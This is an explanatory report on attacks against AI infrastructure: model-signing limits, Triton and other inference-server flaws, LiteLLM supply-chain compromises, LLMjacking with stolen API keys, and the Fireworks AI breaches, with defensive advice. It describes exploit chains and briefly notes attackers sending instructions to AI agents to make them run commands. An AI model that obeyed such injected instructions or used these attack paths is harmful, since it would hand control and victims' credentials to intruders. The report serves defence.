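Someone who controls the training job, as the ShadowRay intruders could have, can alter the weights before the insurer signs them, and the signature will still be valid. It will also be valid if someone has planted a backdoor through the training data. To detect either attack, the insurer would need a trustworthy record of the data and code that produced the weights. HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, describes such records as something the project is "building towards". Attestation could help prove which training program ran, but not that its data was clean. The insurer also cannot repeat the training and compare results, because, as Huynh and Hardouin point out, randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get identical weights.

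A thief with the insurer's signing key can sign any model, and every verifier will accept it until the insurer withdraws the key. The risk is realistic, since the intruder at Hugging Face stole a signing key, though it was for identity tokens. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no lasting key to steal, but a thief who takes over the signer's account or automated signing job can still obtain a new certificate. The public log would then contain a signature that the insurer did not make, which helps only if someone at the insurer is watching the log.

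Signing doesn't protect against an attacker who flips bits in the weights after the server has loaded them, because the server has already verified the file and the copy on disk is still correct. The insurer could send the running model a few fixed questions every few minutes and restart it if the answers turned to nonsense. Reloading the signed file would repair the weights, but the attacker could flip the bits again unless the insurer moved the model to a GPU it did not share.

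## Triton: flaws in the server that holds the model

Checks on a model file end once an inference server loads it, and the model is then only as safe as the server. In August 2025 Wiz disclosed three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server. Together, they could let an attacker take control of the server over the network without a login, a container on the same machine or a malicious model file.

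### What one server holds

The insurer's inference server holds the model's weights and handles staff questions, the passages retrieved to answer them, and the answers. Its pod also holds the credential for downloading the model.

An intruder can often reach other confidential material too. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes GPU machines whose cloud permissions cover stored models and training data, and sometimes other cloud accounts. Many deployments also run a Redis database that caches prompts and another database that records usage. An intruder who reached the cache could read questions staff had asked before the break-in.

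### From an error message to control of the server

Triton runs models built with different frameworks through modules called backends. The flaws were in the Python backend, which other backends also use for some of their work, so an operator may depend on it without choosing it.

One part of this backend receives requests, and a separate process runs the model's code. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write. Each region has a long random name, and its security depends on outsiders not knowing that name.

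Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains how an attacker could get past this:

1. The attacker sends an unusually large request. Triton returns an error message that includes the full name of the private region.
2. Triton lets clients use shared memory of their own, to avoid sending large inputs over the network. The attacker gives Triton the private region's name, and Triton accepts it without checking whose region it is.
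3. The attacker can now read and write the backend's private memory through ordinary requests. That memory contains internal messages and pointers, which tell the program where to find its data. Changing them can lead to control of the whole server.

Wiz withheld the details of the last step. The Hacker News (2025) gives severity scores of 8.1 for CVE-2025-23319, which allows writing outside the intended memory, and 7.5 for CVE-2025-23320, which involves the error message. The third flaw is CVE-2025-23334.

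The attack worked only if the attacker could reach Triton's interface and the server was running a version older than 25.07. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix on 4 August, 81 days later. Wiz advised operators to update both the server and the Python backend.

### Which consequences researchers demonstrated

Wiz lists four possible consequences of the Triton flaws: stealing the model, reading users' data, changing the model's answers and attacking other systems on the network. It reports no demonstration of any of them.

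There is better evidence that an attacker could take control of the server. Triton was a target at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025, where contestants in the AI category had to run code of their choice (Trend Micro, *Pwn2Own Berlin*). Wiz's attempt on Triton failed in the time allowed (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025), though it is unclear whether Wiz used the same chain. The next day a team from Qrious Secure succeeded with four flaws. One was the error message leak, which an attacker could combine with other flaws to run code as root (Zero Day Initiative, *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2025).

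Five of the seven attempts on Triton worked, but four of them used flaws that NVIDIA already knew about and had not yet patched. According to *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, 2025), NVIDIA had assigned four engineers to examine Triton and its container toolkit before the contest, and the engineers found more than 20 flaws. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz's team gained root on Triton through a different flaw, which NVIDIA fixed in September.

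Control of the server makes the four consequences plausible, but each requires something more.

An attacker who can run code on the Triton server can normally read the model's weights file, but to steal the model they still have to copy 140 gigabytes out of the cluster.

**Reading users' data** takes the least extra work. The private region carries data between the two parts of the backend, so an attacker might see some questions and answers after step 2, without taking over the server. Wiz does not report capturing any.

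An intruder could add instructions to a question before the model processes it, or rewrite the answer afterwards. The weights would stay the same, so their signature would still be valid. The intruder could limit the changes to answers about flood cover, or to those sent to one employee.

This would be hard to notice, because an intruder on the server could recognise regular test questions and leave those answers alone. The insurer would be safer recording answers at the gateway, where the intruder cannot edit them, and putting a sample of the same questions to a clean copy of the model. The insurer would have to compare the meaning of the answers, not the exact text, because language models usually choose words partly at random.

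**Moving further into the network** depends on the credentials in the pod and the systems the pod can contact. The agent in the Hugging Face intrusion moved this way, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it through Triton.

Wiz's Nir Ohfeld said in August 2025 that there was no evidence of attackers using the Triton flaws, according to Dataconomy (2025).

### The same mistakes in other servers

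Similar flaws had appeared before, such as CVE-2023-43654, which let an unauthenticated attacker make TorchServe download a file from any address. Researchers have since found several servers that have almost identical mistakes, partly because their developers copied each other's code.

In *ShadowMQ*, written for Oligo, Lumelsky (2025) traces one such mistake. Large models often run on several machines that must exchange messages. Some inference servers sent these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unpacked them with pickle, which can run code as it reads data. The servers did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could deliver one could run code on the server.

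Lumelsky first found this in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. The same pattern was in vLLM, one of the most popular servers for language models, and in SGLang, whose vulnerable file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both.

| Software | CVE | Developers' response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that cannot run code |
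| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check on messages |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with a safer format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

Lumelsky describes the vLLM flaw as fixed, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* shows that the maintainers chose not to repair the old engine. They advised anyone still using it across several machines to keep those machines on a secure network.

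Oligo recorded demonstrations of the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. Much other software also uses ZeroMQ, so that total is not a count of vulnerable AI servers.

The pattern continued in 2026. Averlon's *CVE-2026-3059* describes it in another part of SGLang. LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a similar flaw that let an attacker make the server connect to the attacker's machine and unpack a malicious message. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* dates the public report to 29 July and the fix, in version 0.16.0, to 19 August. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-76850*, the flaw affects only installations that split the work of answering a request between separate engines.

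In October a related flaw appeared in LMCache, an add-on for vLLM. It was unpatched when The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported it. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists versions from 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6 as affected.

Revealing error messages are another recurring problem. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which address to target. vLLM's error message for an invalid image included one of these addresses. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) states that this cut the number of possibilities from about four billion to about eight. An attacker could combine this leak with a flaw in video-decoding software to run code on the server.

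The attack worked on versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, but only if the server ran a model that accepts video. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) warns that requiring an API key did not stop the attack, because one route into the server processed the request before checking the key.

The repair was also incomplete. In January 2026 vLLM's developers wrote a function that removes memory addresses from error messages, but six days later they added a new interface that did not use it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) lists five places where addresses could still leak in versions up to 0.23.0. A leaked address makes other memory flaws easier to exploit, though it does not let an attacker run code by itself.

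### How soon attacks on LMDeploy began

The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that attackers had begun exploiting another LMDeploy flaw, CVE-2026-33626, less than 13 hours after its disclosure. The figure comes from an attack that Sysdig recorded on a honeypot.

LMDeploy can run models that describe images, and its server fetches an image when a user supplies the web address. Before version 0.12.3, the server did not check whether the address belonged to the company's internal network, so an outsider could make it contact systems they could not reach directly.

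Sysdig gives these times, in UTC:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Advisory published on LMDeploy's own project page | 18 April, 15:09 |
| Advisory published in GitHub's main list | 21 April, 15:04 |
| First attack on the honeypot | 22 April, 03:35 |

The attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on the main list, and about three and a half days after it appeared on the project page. Sysdig counts from the main list because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search for. It set up the honeypot only after the advisory came out, so it could not have seen an earlier attack.

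The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. They first tried to get cloud credentials from the metadata service. Later, they looked for databases on the same machine, tested whether the server could contact the internet and tried to disconnect one part of a distributed LMDeploy system from another. The target was a decoy, so the requests are evidence of what an attacker wanted from an inference server, but not that any company lost data.

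No exploit code was public at the time. Sysdig argues that the advisory gave enough detail to write an exploit and that language models make this faster, but it presents no evidence that this attacker used a language model. LMDeploy was attacked even though it is much less popular than vLLM, so running little-known software is poor protection.

The attack on the honeypot shows that an operator who patches once a month can be too late, though a single case is not enough to establish how quickly attackers usually move.

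### Why these servers are slow to patch

Updating an ordinary web service on Kubernetes is usually quick. Kubernetes starts a new pod, waits until it is ready and then stops an old one. Each of these steps is harder with an inference server.

Suppose the insurer runs two copies of its model on eight GPUs, four for each copy. The new pod also needs four GPUs, but none are free, so the update waits. The insurer can rent more GPUs, if its provider has any, or stop one copy first and serve everyone from the other.

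The new pod then has to download a container image, which may be many gigabytes because it includes NVIDIA's software libraries, and load the weights:

- At 1 gigabyte per second: 140 ÷ 1 = 140 seconds
- At 0.1 gigabytes per second: 140 ÷ 0.1 = 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes

Loading times like these are a good reason to wait for a quiet evening, but they cannot explain a delay of weeks. Testing probably takes longer, because operators need to check whether the new version runs the model more slowly or rejects its configuration. Some operators may not know that they need the update. Sysdig says companies often deploy inference servers without the usual security review, and that vulnerability scanners may not cover them until long after a disclosure.

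Triton also needs repeated patching. After the two rounds of fixes in August and September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a critical flaw in May 2026 and more flaws in August 2026. Sources disagree about which version fixes the August 2026 flaws. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) gives 26.06, while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists only versions before 26.05 as affected. Installing 26.06 or later satisfies both.

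Criminals benefit from such delays. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that many of the victims appeared to run outdated AI software, including a program that attackers probably entered through a flaw for which a fix had been available since April.

### Limiting the damage before a patch

NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* advises operators to put Triton behind a gateway that authenticates users rather than expose it directly to an untrusted network. If a network policy had enforced this, unauthenticated attackers could not have exploited the Triton flaws, but an intruder with a stolen staff account might have.

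The gateway should therefore forward only the kinds of request staff need. Triton's standard build turns on many other functions, including the one that lets clients use shared memory. If the insurer had blocked that function, the attacker could still have learned the private region's name but probably could not have used it.

Relying on the inference server's own login is riskier. The Triton flaw of May 2026 let attackers bypass authentication in all versions before 26.03. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) lists its severity as 9.8.

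Mounting the weights as read-only stops an intruder from replacing the model file with an altered one that would load at every restart. It doesn't stop an intruder from copying the weights or changing answers in memory. NVIDIA also recommends leaving Triton's option to load new models while running at its default setting, which is off, because anyone who can add a model may be able to run code.

Blocking outbound connections helps against several of these attacks. Sysdig recommends letting inference servers contact only model storage and logging services. This would block a direct transfer of the weights, and it would have stopped LMDeploy from connecting to an attacker's machine to collect a malicious message. The insurer could no longer fetch images from web addresses, but staff could upload them instead.

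An intruder could still send stolen data out through the gateway, disguised as answers. Limiting the size and number of answers would make a large theft slow and conspicuous, because 140 gigabytes would take 140,000 answers at one megabyte each. The limits would not stop the theft of a password, which would fit in a single answer.

The insurer should therefore limit what the server's credentials can do. The pod needs to read one model, not the training data or other accounts. On Amazon's cloud, operators can require a newer version of the metadata service that refuses simple requests like the ones LMDeploy could make. Sysdig considers this the most worthwhile single measure against this kind of flaw. Operators who had a vulnerable LMDeploy server open to the internet should also replace its credentials, because the update does not cancel any that an attacker has already copied.

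## LiteLLM: theft of the keys that give access to models

When a company pays to use another company's model, its software sends an API key, a secret string, with each request, and the provider charges the key's owner. An intruder can steal this key, but can't copy the model's weights because the company doesn't have them. LLMjacking often begins with such a theft. Many companies now keep all their API keys in one program, called an AI gateway. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, one of the most popular gateways.

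### What an AI gateway holds

Suppose the insurer runs its own model for claims but also pays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for access to theirs. Without a gateway, every application would need a key for each provider. Instead, an application can send its request to the gateway with a key that works only there. The gateway checks that key, forwards the request with the right provider's key and records the cost.

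The gateway therefore needs every provider's key, and it also has its own master key for administrators. Keeping the provider keys in the gateway saves the insurer from copying them into dozens of pods, but one break-in can expose them all. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* quotes a warning from the security company Check Point that these keys give "direct, billable access" to providers with no further login.

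LiteLLM is open-source software from BerriAI that supports about 140 providers. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* puts its downloads at 97 million a month, though automated builds probably account for many of them. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* gives a better idea of how many companies use LiteLLM, reporting it in more than a third of the cloud environments Wiz monitors.

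### The March 2026 compromise

BerriAI used an automated system to test, scan and publish each release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how they believe attackers took control of publishing. All the steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI. One step ran the security scanner Trivy, which BerriAI had not pinned to a specific version. After attackers compromised Trivy, the system ran an altered copy that could read the publishing credentials.

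The attackers then bypassed BerriAI's system and uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the criminal group whose tools the PCPJack worm deletes.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and dates the first to 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.7 carried the malware in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if nobody used LiteLLM.

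The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled an official LiteLLM one. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters.

Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts PyPI's block at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC, which is the safer period to check.

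LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. Companies were at risk if their software fetched the newest LiteLLM package, sometimes because another AI tool required it.

The number of victims became clearer in August, when the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the firm linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Being listed does not show how much a company lost or whether anyone used its keys.

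Neither LiteLLM's notice nor Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026) gives a CVE number for the March packages. The packages are listed in OSV, a public database, as *PYSEC-2026-2*. A scanner that looks only for CVE numbers could therefore miss them.

### A second malicious release in October

After March, BerriAI separated the steps of its release process and began replacing its long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones. But on 21 October 2026, according to LiteLLM, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

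LiteLLM first suspected a recently patched software flaw, but later traced the attack to an exposed master key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that someone had put a file containing the key in a public repository on 27 May. Staff noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter an experimental LiteLLM system and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner.

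The attacker used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had required a specially protected account to approve each release, but that week it had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers trigger and approve one. The attacker used one engineer's token to trigger the release and the other's to approve it.

The package was on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes and received roughly 49,000 downloads. This time the attackers also altered the official container images, including the one tagged "latest". A Kubernetes pod that fetched that tag during the attack would have received the malware. Checking the release's signature would probably not have helped, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed it.

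Wiz recommends waiting 24 hours before installing any new package, which would have avoided both attacks. However, the delay leaves users exposed for longer when a release fixes a serious flaw. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* (2026) describes one such case from April. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, identify the flaw as CVE-2026-42208, in the code that checks users' keys. Operators could exempt urgent fixes from the delay after checking them by hand.

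### What attackers did to Wiz's decoys

Wiz also ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, the model server Ollama, the database ChromaDB and several tools for building AI agents, including Flowise, LangChain and Langflow. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, describes three patterns of attack.

Some attackers targeted LiteLLM's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents use outside tools such as databases and messaging services. LiteLLM's function for testing a connection to an MCP tool ran whatever command the tool's description contained. Attackers supplied a command that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then returned a normal reply, so the test appeared to succeed. Exploiting this flaw, CVE-2026-42271, required a valid gateway key unless attackers combined it with a flaw in Starlette, a library LiteLLM uses.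 Another flaw, CVE-2026-59822, made LiteLLM's MCP gateway accept any token, even a single character.

Other attackers sent instructions to AI agents without being able to see the agents' answers. To find agents that would run commands, they used the same domain-lookup test as the ShadowRay attackers. Wiz saw the resulting activity but did not capture the prompts, so its example prompt is a reconstruction. Successful attacks of this kind also ended with a cryptocurrency miner.

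The third pattern is that some attackers seemed to know LiteLLM well. A general-purpose credential thief searches files, but LiteLLM's master key was not in a file on these machines. The attackers read it from the running program's memory, using LiteLLM's exact internal name for it. They also checked the locations of LiteLLM's configuration files. On decoys that still had the default master key, they asked the model to identify itself, which would show whose model the gateway could reach.

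Wiz notes that whoever wrote the attackers' tool may have been the one with this knowledge. LiteLLM's code is public, so gaining that knowledge would not have required inside access. Wiz doesn't give the number of attacks of each kind, so the study is better evidence of the methods criminals use than of how often they use them.

Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) reports that Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Attempts to exploit an open AI service began within hours after a search engine for internet-connected machines listed it.

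### From stolen key to a million-dollar bill

Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after attackers broke into a company through an outdated web application and stole its cloud credentials. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) reports Sysdig's estimate that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

By November 2026 Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, had seen much larger bills while investigating cases in finance, retail, technology and transport. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports charges of more than $100,000 in one day and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access. These are sums from particular cases, not typical losses.

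A thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. A group that Google calls UNC6993 got in through a misconfigured service account key. It tried to create more keys and turn on related services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Another attacker used a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway, CVE-2026-40217, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

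In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the intruder turned them on with stolen keys. A company can therefore receive a large AI bill without using AI itself. Mandiant advises watching for changes to AI accounts and services.

Wiz followed two companies' keys after thieves stole them from one of the platforms attacked that autumn. Infobae gives the timings:

| | First key | Second key |
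|---|---|---|
| First test | 30 minutes after the theft | 30 minutes after the theft |
| Start of mass use | On the fourth day | After seven days |
| Calls to Amazon's Bedrock AI service | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
| Successful calls | About 90% | More than 1 million |

The first test of each key was a single request from a home internet address that was being used to try several organisations' keys. The first key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that the key still worked. A program with the same version number examined both keys before the mass use began. The LiteLLM thieves in October were slower. They tested stolen cloud credentials for access to AI models after about four and a half hours.

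These delays gave the victims several days to cancel the keys, but only if they noticed a few stray requests, because the total bill would hardly have changed before the fourth day. The number of calls is also a poor guide to the cost, since prices vary between models and long requests cost more than short ones. Wiz estimates that calls made with the two keys cost more than $100,000 in total at list prices, or roughly 6 cents per successful call, while the calls in Google's million-dollar case cost nearly $2 each.

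### Who buys stolen access

The person who steals a key often isn't the one who uses it. Google found that some groups break into companies while others run "LLM Mixers", which combine many stolen keys into one service. Subscribers send requests to the mixer, which forwards each one with a key that still works, so they may never learn which company is paying.

One mixer, Jet Night, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night could profit only by using stolen keys. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably after victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says some sellers promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account.

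Google found access sold at discounts of up to 97%, while silver.inc, the marketplace behind the attacks Pillar recorded, sold it at 40 to 60% off. Demand seems to be rising, since the average price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026). Criminals want powerful models for their own attacks, and some buyers may want large numbers of answers to train a rival model.

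### A month of break-ins at AI platforms

Many companies build and run their AI applications on hosting platforms, which store the applications' environment variables and the keys in them. In October and early November 2026, at least 14 such platforms reported security incidents. Wiz's first list, dated 30 October, had nine platforms, from Fireworks AI (6 October) to Northflank. Wiz then added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev, Chainstack, kernel.sh and Blacksmith. By the time iTnews published *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, the list had grown to 15.

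Railway published one of the most detailed accounts. An intruder entered on 20 October through an unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' applications, and took a credential meant for tasks such as uploading container images. Another internal system accepted the same credential and exposed Railway's source code. In that code, the intruder found a configuration mistake that led to a machine that could decrypt customers' variables.

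The intruder decrypted variables from up to 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. Database logs show searches for variables with names like those of AI providers' keys, so the intruder was clearly looking for these keys. Railway estimates the unauthorised use of the keys at $740,000. Amazon and Google have begun refunds, but OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, has refused. Railway has promised to cover whatever the providers do not refund.

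Users of OpenCode, a coding tool attacked on 16 October, reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. Another platform, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its incident. Northflank told customers to assume that intruders had taken all their environment variables. Menow's *Des clés API d'IA utilisées sans autorisation* points out that customers have to cancel an old key with the provider that issued it, because replacing the key on the platform doesn't cancel it.

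Wiz found neither a common vulnerability nor enough evidence to blame one group. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of automated agents, but different attackers can use similar tools. The malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October cannot have caused the break-ins at Fireworks, OpenCode or Railway, which began earlier. A shared market for stolen keys could have drawn separate groups to the same kind of target.

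The cluster may also be part of a wider increase. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports on a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and security companies. Most of them saw 30 to 100% more attacks in October than a year earlier or in other months of 2026. However, Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in cases, and Rapid7 saw 41% more attacks but no increase in critical ones.

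### Compared with password theft and mining

Attackers get in through familiar weaknesses, such as a key left in a public file, an unpatched server or a credential with too many permissions. Check Point says the flaws it found in LiteLLM also belong to well-understood classes of error. The uses of a stolen credential have changed more than the ways of getting in. A stolen database password is useful for the data it protects, but a stolen AI key can be sold even if it gives no access to confidential records.

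LLMjacking, like the cryptocurrency mining on Ray clusters, makes the victim pay for someone else's computing. But while a miner needs a machine and earns money slowly, a thief with an AI key can spend the victim's money from anywhere, as fast as the provider allows. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed them down.

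Mining also leaves traces in the cluster, such as busy processors and unfamiliar programs. Someone using a copied key contacts the provider directly, so the traffic bypasses the insurer's monitoring and egress rules, and the evidence is in the provider's usage records. Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to mining, but Wiz found miners on its decoys, which suggests that many have not switched.

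### Limiting what a stolen key can do

If both of the keys Wiz traced had expired after an hour, the thieves could have tested them but not used them days later. For models that its cloud provider hosts, the insurer can give the gateway's pod a temporary credential through the pod's service account. If an outside provider accepts only ordinary API keys, the insurer still has to store one. Expiry also doesn't stop an intruder who stays in the pod and collects each new credential. In CrowdStrike's case, the attacker used a long-lived key to obtain temporary credentials.

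Giving each workload its own key makes misuse easier to trace and lets the insurer cancel one key without stopping the other workloads. This works well if a thief takes one application's key, but it protects less against a break-in at the gateway, which holds all the provider keys, or at a hosting platform that stores them together.

Some services can restrict a key to certain network addresses, so that a copied key would fail from a home connection like the ones in Wiz's first tests. On Kubernetes, the insurer would need to send the gateway's traffic through a fixed address, because nodes are added and removed. An intruder inside the gateway could still send requests from the permitted address, so the insurer also needs to patch the gateway and keep it off the public internet.

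A spending cap limits the loss however the thief got the key. The provider has to enforce it as a hard limit, because a thief with the provider's key bypasses the gateway's budget checks. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) quotes Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock, who recommends such caps and a separate key for each project. An email alert may arrive too late. At the rate of Google's million-dollar case, about $125,000 an hour, a thief would spend $5,000 in under two and a half minutes.

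A thief who reaches the cap also cuts off the insurer's own staff. A separate cap for each workload would keep the others running. A cap also fails if the stolen credential can change it. ITmedia describes a Mandiant case in which the intruder used the victim's cloud account to request a larger GPU allowance. The credential that calls the models should therefore have no permission to raise limits, create keys or turn on new services.

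## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026: stolen customer data and models

Fireworks AI runs open models for companies that don't want to operate their own GPUs. In October 2026 intruders broke into its systems twice and accessed customers' credentials, datasets and model weights. Uber, the document-software company Notion and the coding-tool company Cursor each traced a theft of their data to Fireworks.

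### What Fireworks holds for its customers

Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the company has more than 10,000 customers. According to its documentation, Fireworks AI charges for answering requests on shared machines, running a model on machines reserved for one customer, and training. Some customers bring their own models. Willison (2025) noted that Cursor hosted its custom models on Fireworks AI.

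If the insurer moved its claims model to Fireworks, Fireworks would hold the fine-tuned weights, the letters used to train them, and the insurer's usage and payment records. It would probably also hold some of the insurer's keys, because a customer improves a model by supplying an evaluator, a program that scores the model's answers. An evaluator often needs credentials for other services, such as a second company's model that does the grading.

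Fireworks AI tells customers to put these credentials in its secret store and never in the evaluator's code or the dataset. When the evaluator runs, Fireworks passes it the stored secrets as environment variables. This helps prevent accidental leaks, but it also lets someone with enough access inside Fireworks collect many customers' keys in the same way.

### The two intrusions

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information* says the credentials belonged to an employee. Fireworks had not said how the intruder got them, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026).

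The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. On 23 October the provider had a security incident, and the next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it detected and stopped the intrusion the same day.

Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Development machines are easy to overlook. Engineers copy real data to them for testing but may guard them less closely than the systems customers use.

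Fireworks linked the early October intrusion to a criminal group that makes money from LLMjacking. It did not say who was behind the second one, according to Claims Journal. Neither intrusion was reported to involve a flaw in Kubernetes or in a model.

### How the account of the losses changed

Fireworks' description of what the intruders had reached grew over a month.

| Date (2026) | What Fireworks said |
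|---|---|
| 9 October | Someone read secrets used in evaluation jobs. There was no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or requests to models |
| 2 November | It told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of data, which at first looked like synthetic test data |
| 6 November | It told Notion that the intruders might have reached real customer data |
| 8 November | It confirmed to Notion which data was affected, including chat transcripts |
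| 9 November | Its updated bulletin added account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and "incomplete models" |

Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still repeated the first statement on 7 November, shortly before the last one appeared.

Fireworks said it knew only of access to stored secrets when it published the first bulletin, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Some of the later losses came from the second intrusion, which had not happened yet. But Fireworks' update lists the datasets and incomplete models as findings from its investigation of the first intrusion, so the reassurance of 9 October turned out to be wrong about the incident it described.

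A vendor can honestly report "no evidence of access" three days into an investigation simply because nobody has finished reading the logs. Customers should still replace every key the vendor holds and assume that the vendor may later add to the list of what was accessed.

It is still unclear what happened to the model weights. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that the attackers accessed "incomplete model weights", while Cybernews omits the word "incomplete". The word could mean that the models were still being trained or that the attackers reached only parts of the files. The difference matters to the models' owners because a thief can use a checkpoint from late in training but can do little with a file missing half its layers. The public accounts don't name the owners, give the number of models, or show that the attackers copied the weights rather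 than only opening them.

### Uber: driving licences read with a valid key

Uber had set up cloud storage for Fireworks to use, under the supervision of Uber's security team. On 7 October an intruder used Fireworks' credentials to access the storage and took images of driving licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

ITPro counted at least 16,236 affected drivers from filings in several US states. The number later rose to 149,346 people notified, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

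None of the alerts on Uber's storage went off. Its lawyers told Iowa's attorney general that the intruder had used valid credentials and "data flows enabled by the compromise on the service provider's system". The requests therefore seem to have looked like Fireworks' normal work. If they also came from Fireworks' own machines, restricting the key to Fireworks' network addresses would not have blocked them. An alert on the amount of data read in a day might have worked better, as might deleting each image once Fireworks had processed it.

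One precaution did limit the damage. The credentials opened only the storage made for Fireworks and none of Uber's other systems.

Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, the day before the theft, but did not tell Uber until 9 October. Uber cut the connection that day. If Fireworks had warned Uber on 6 October, Uber might have cut the connection before the theft.

### Notion: chats that were not supposed to be kept

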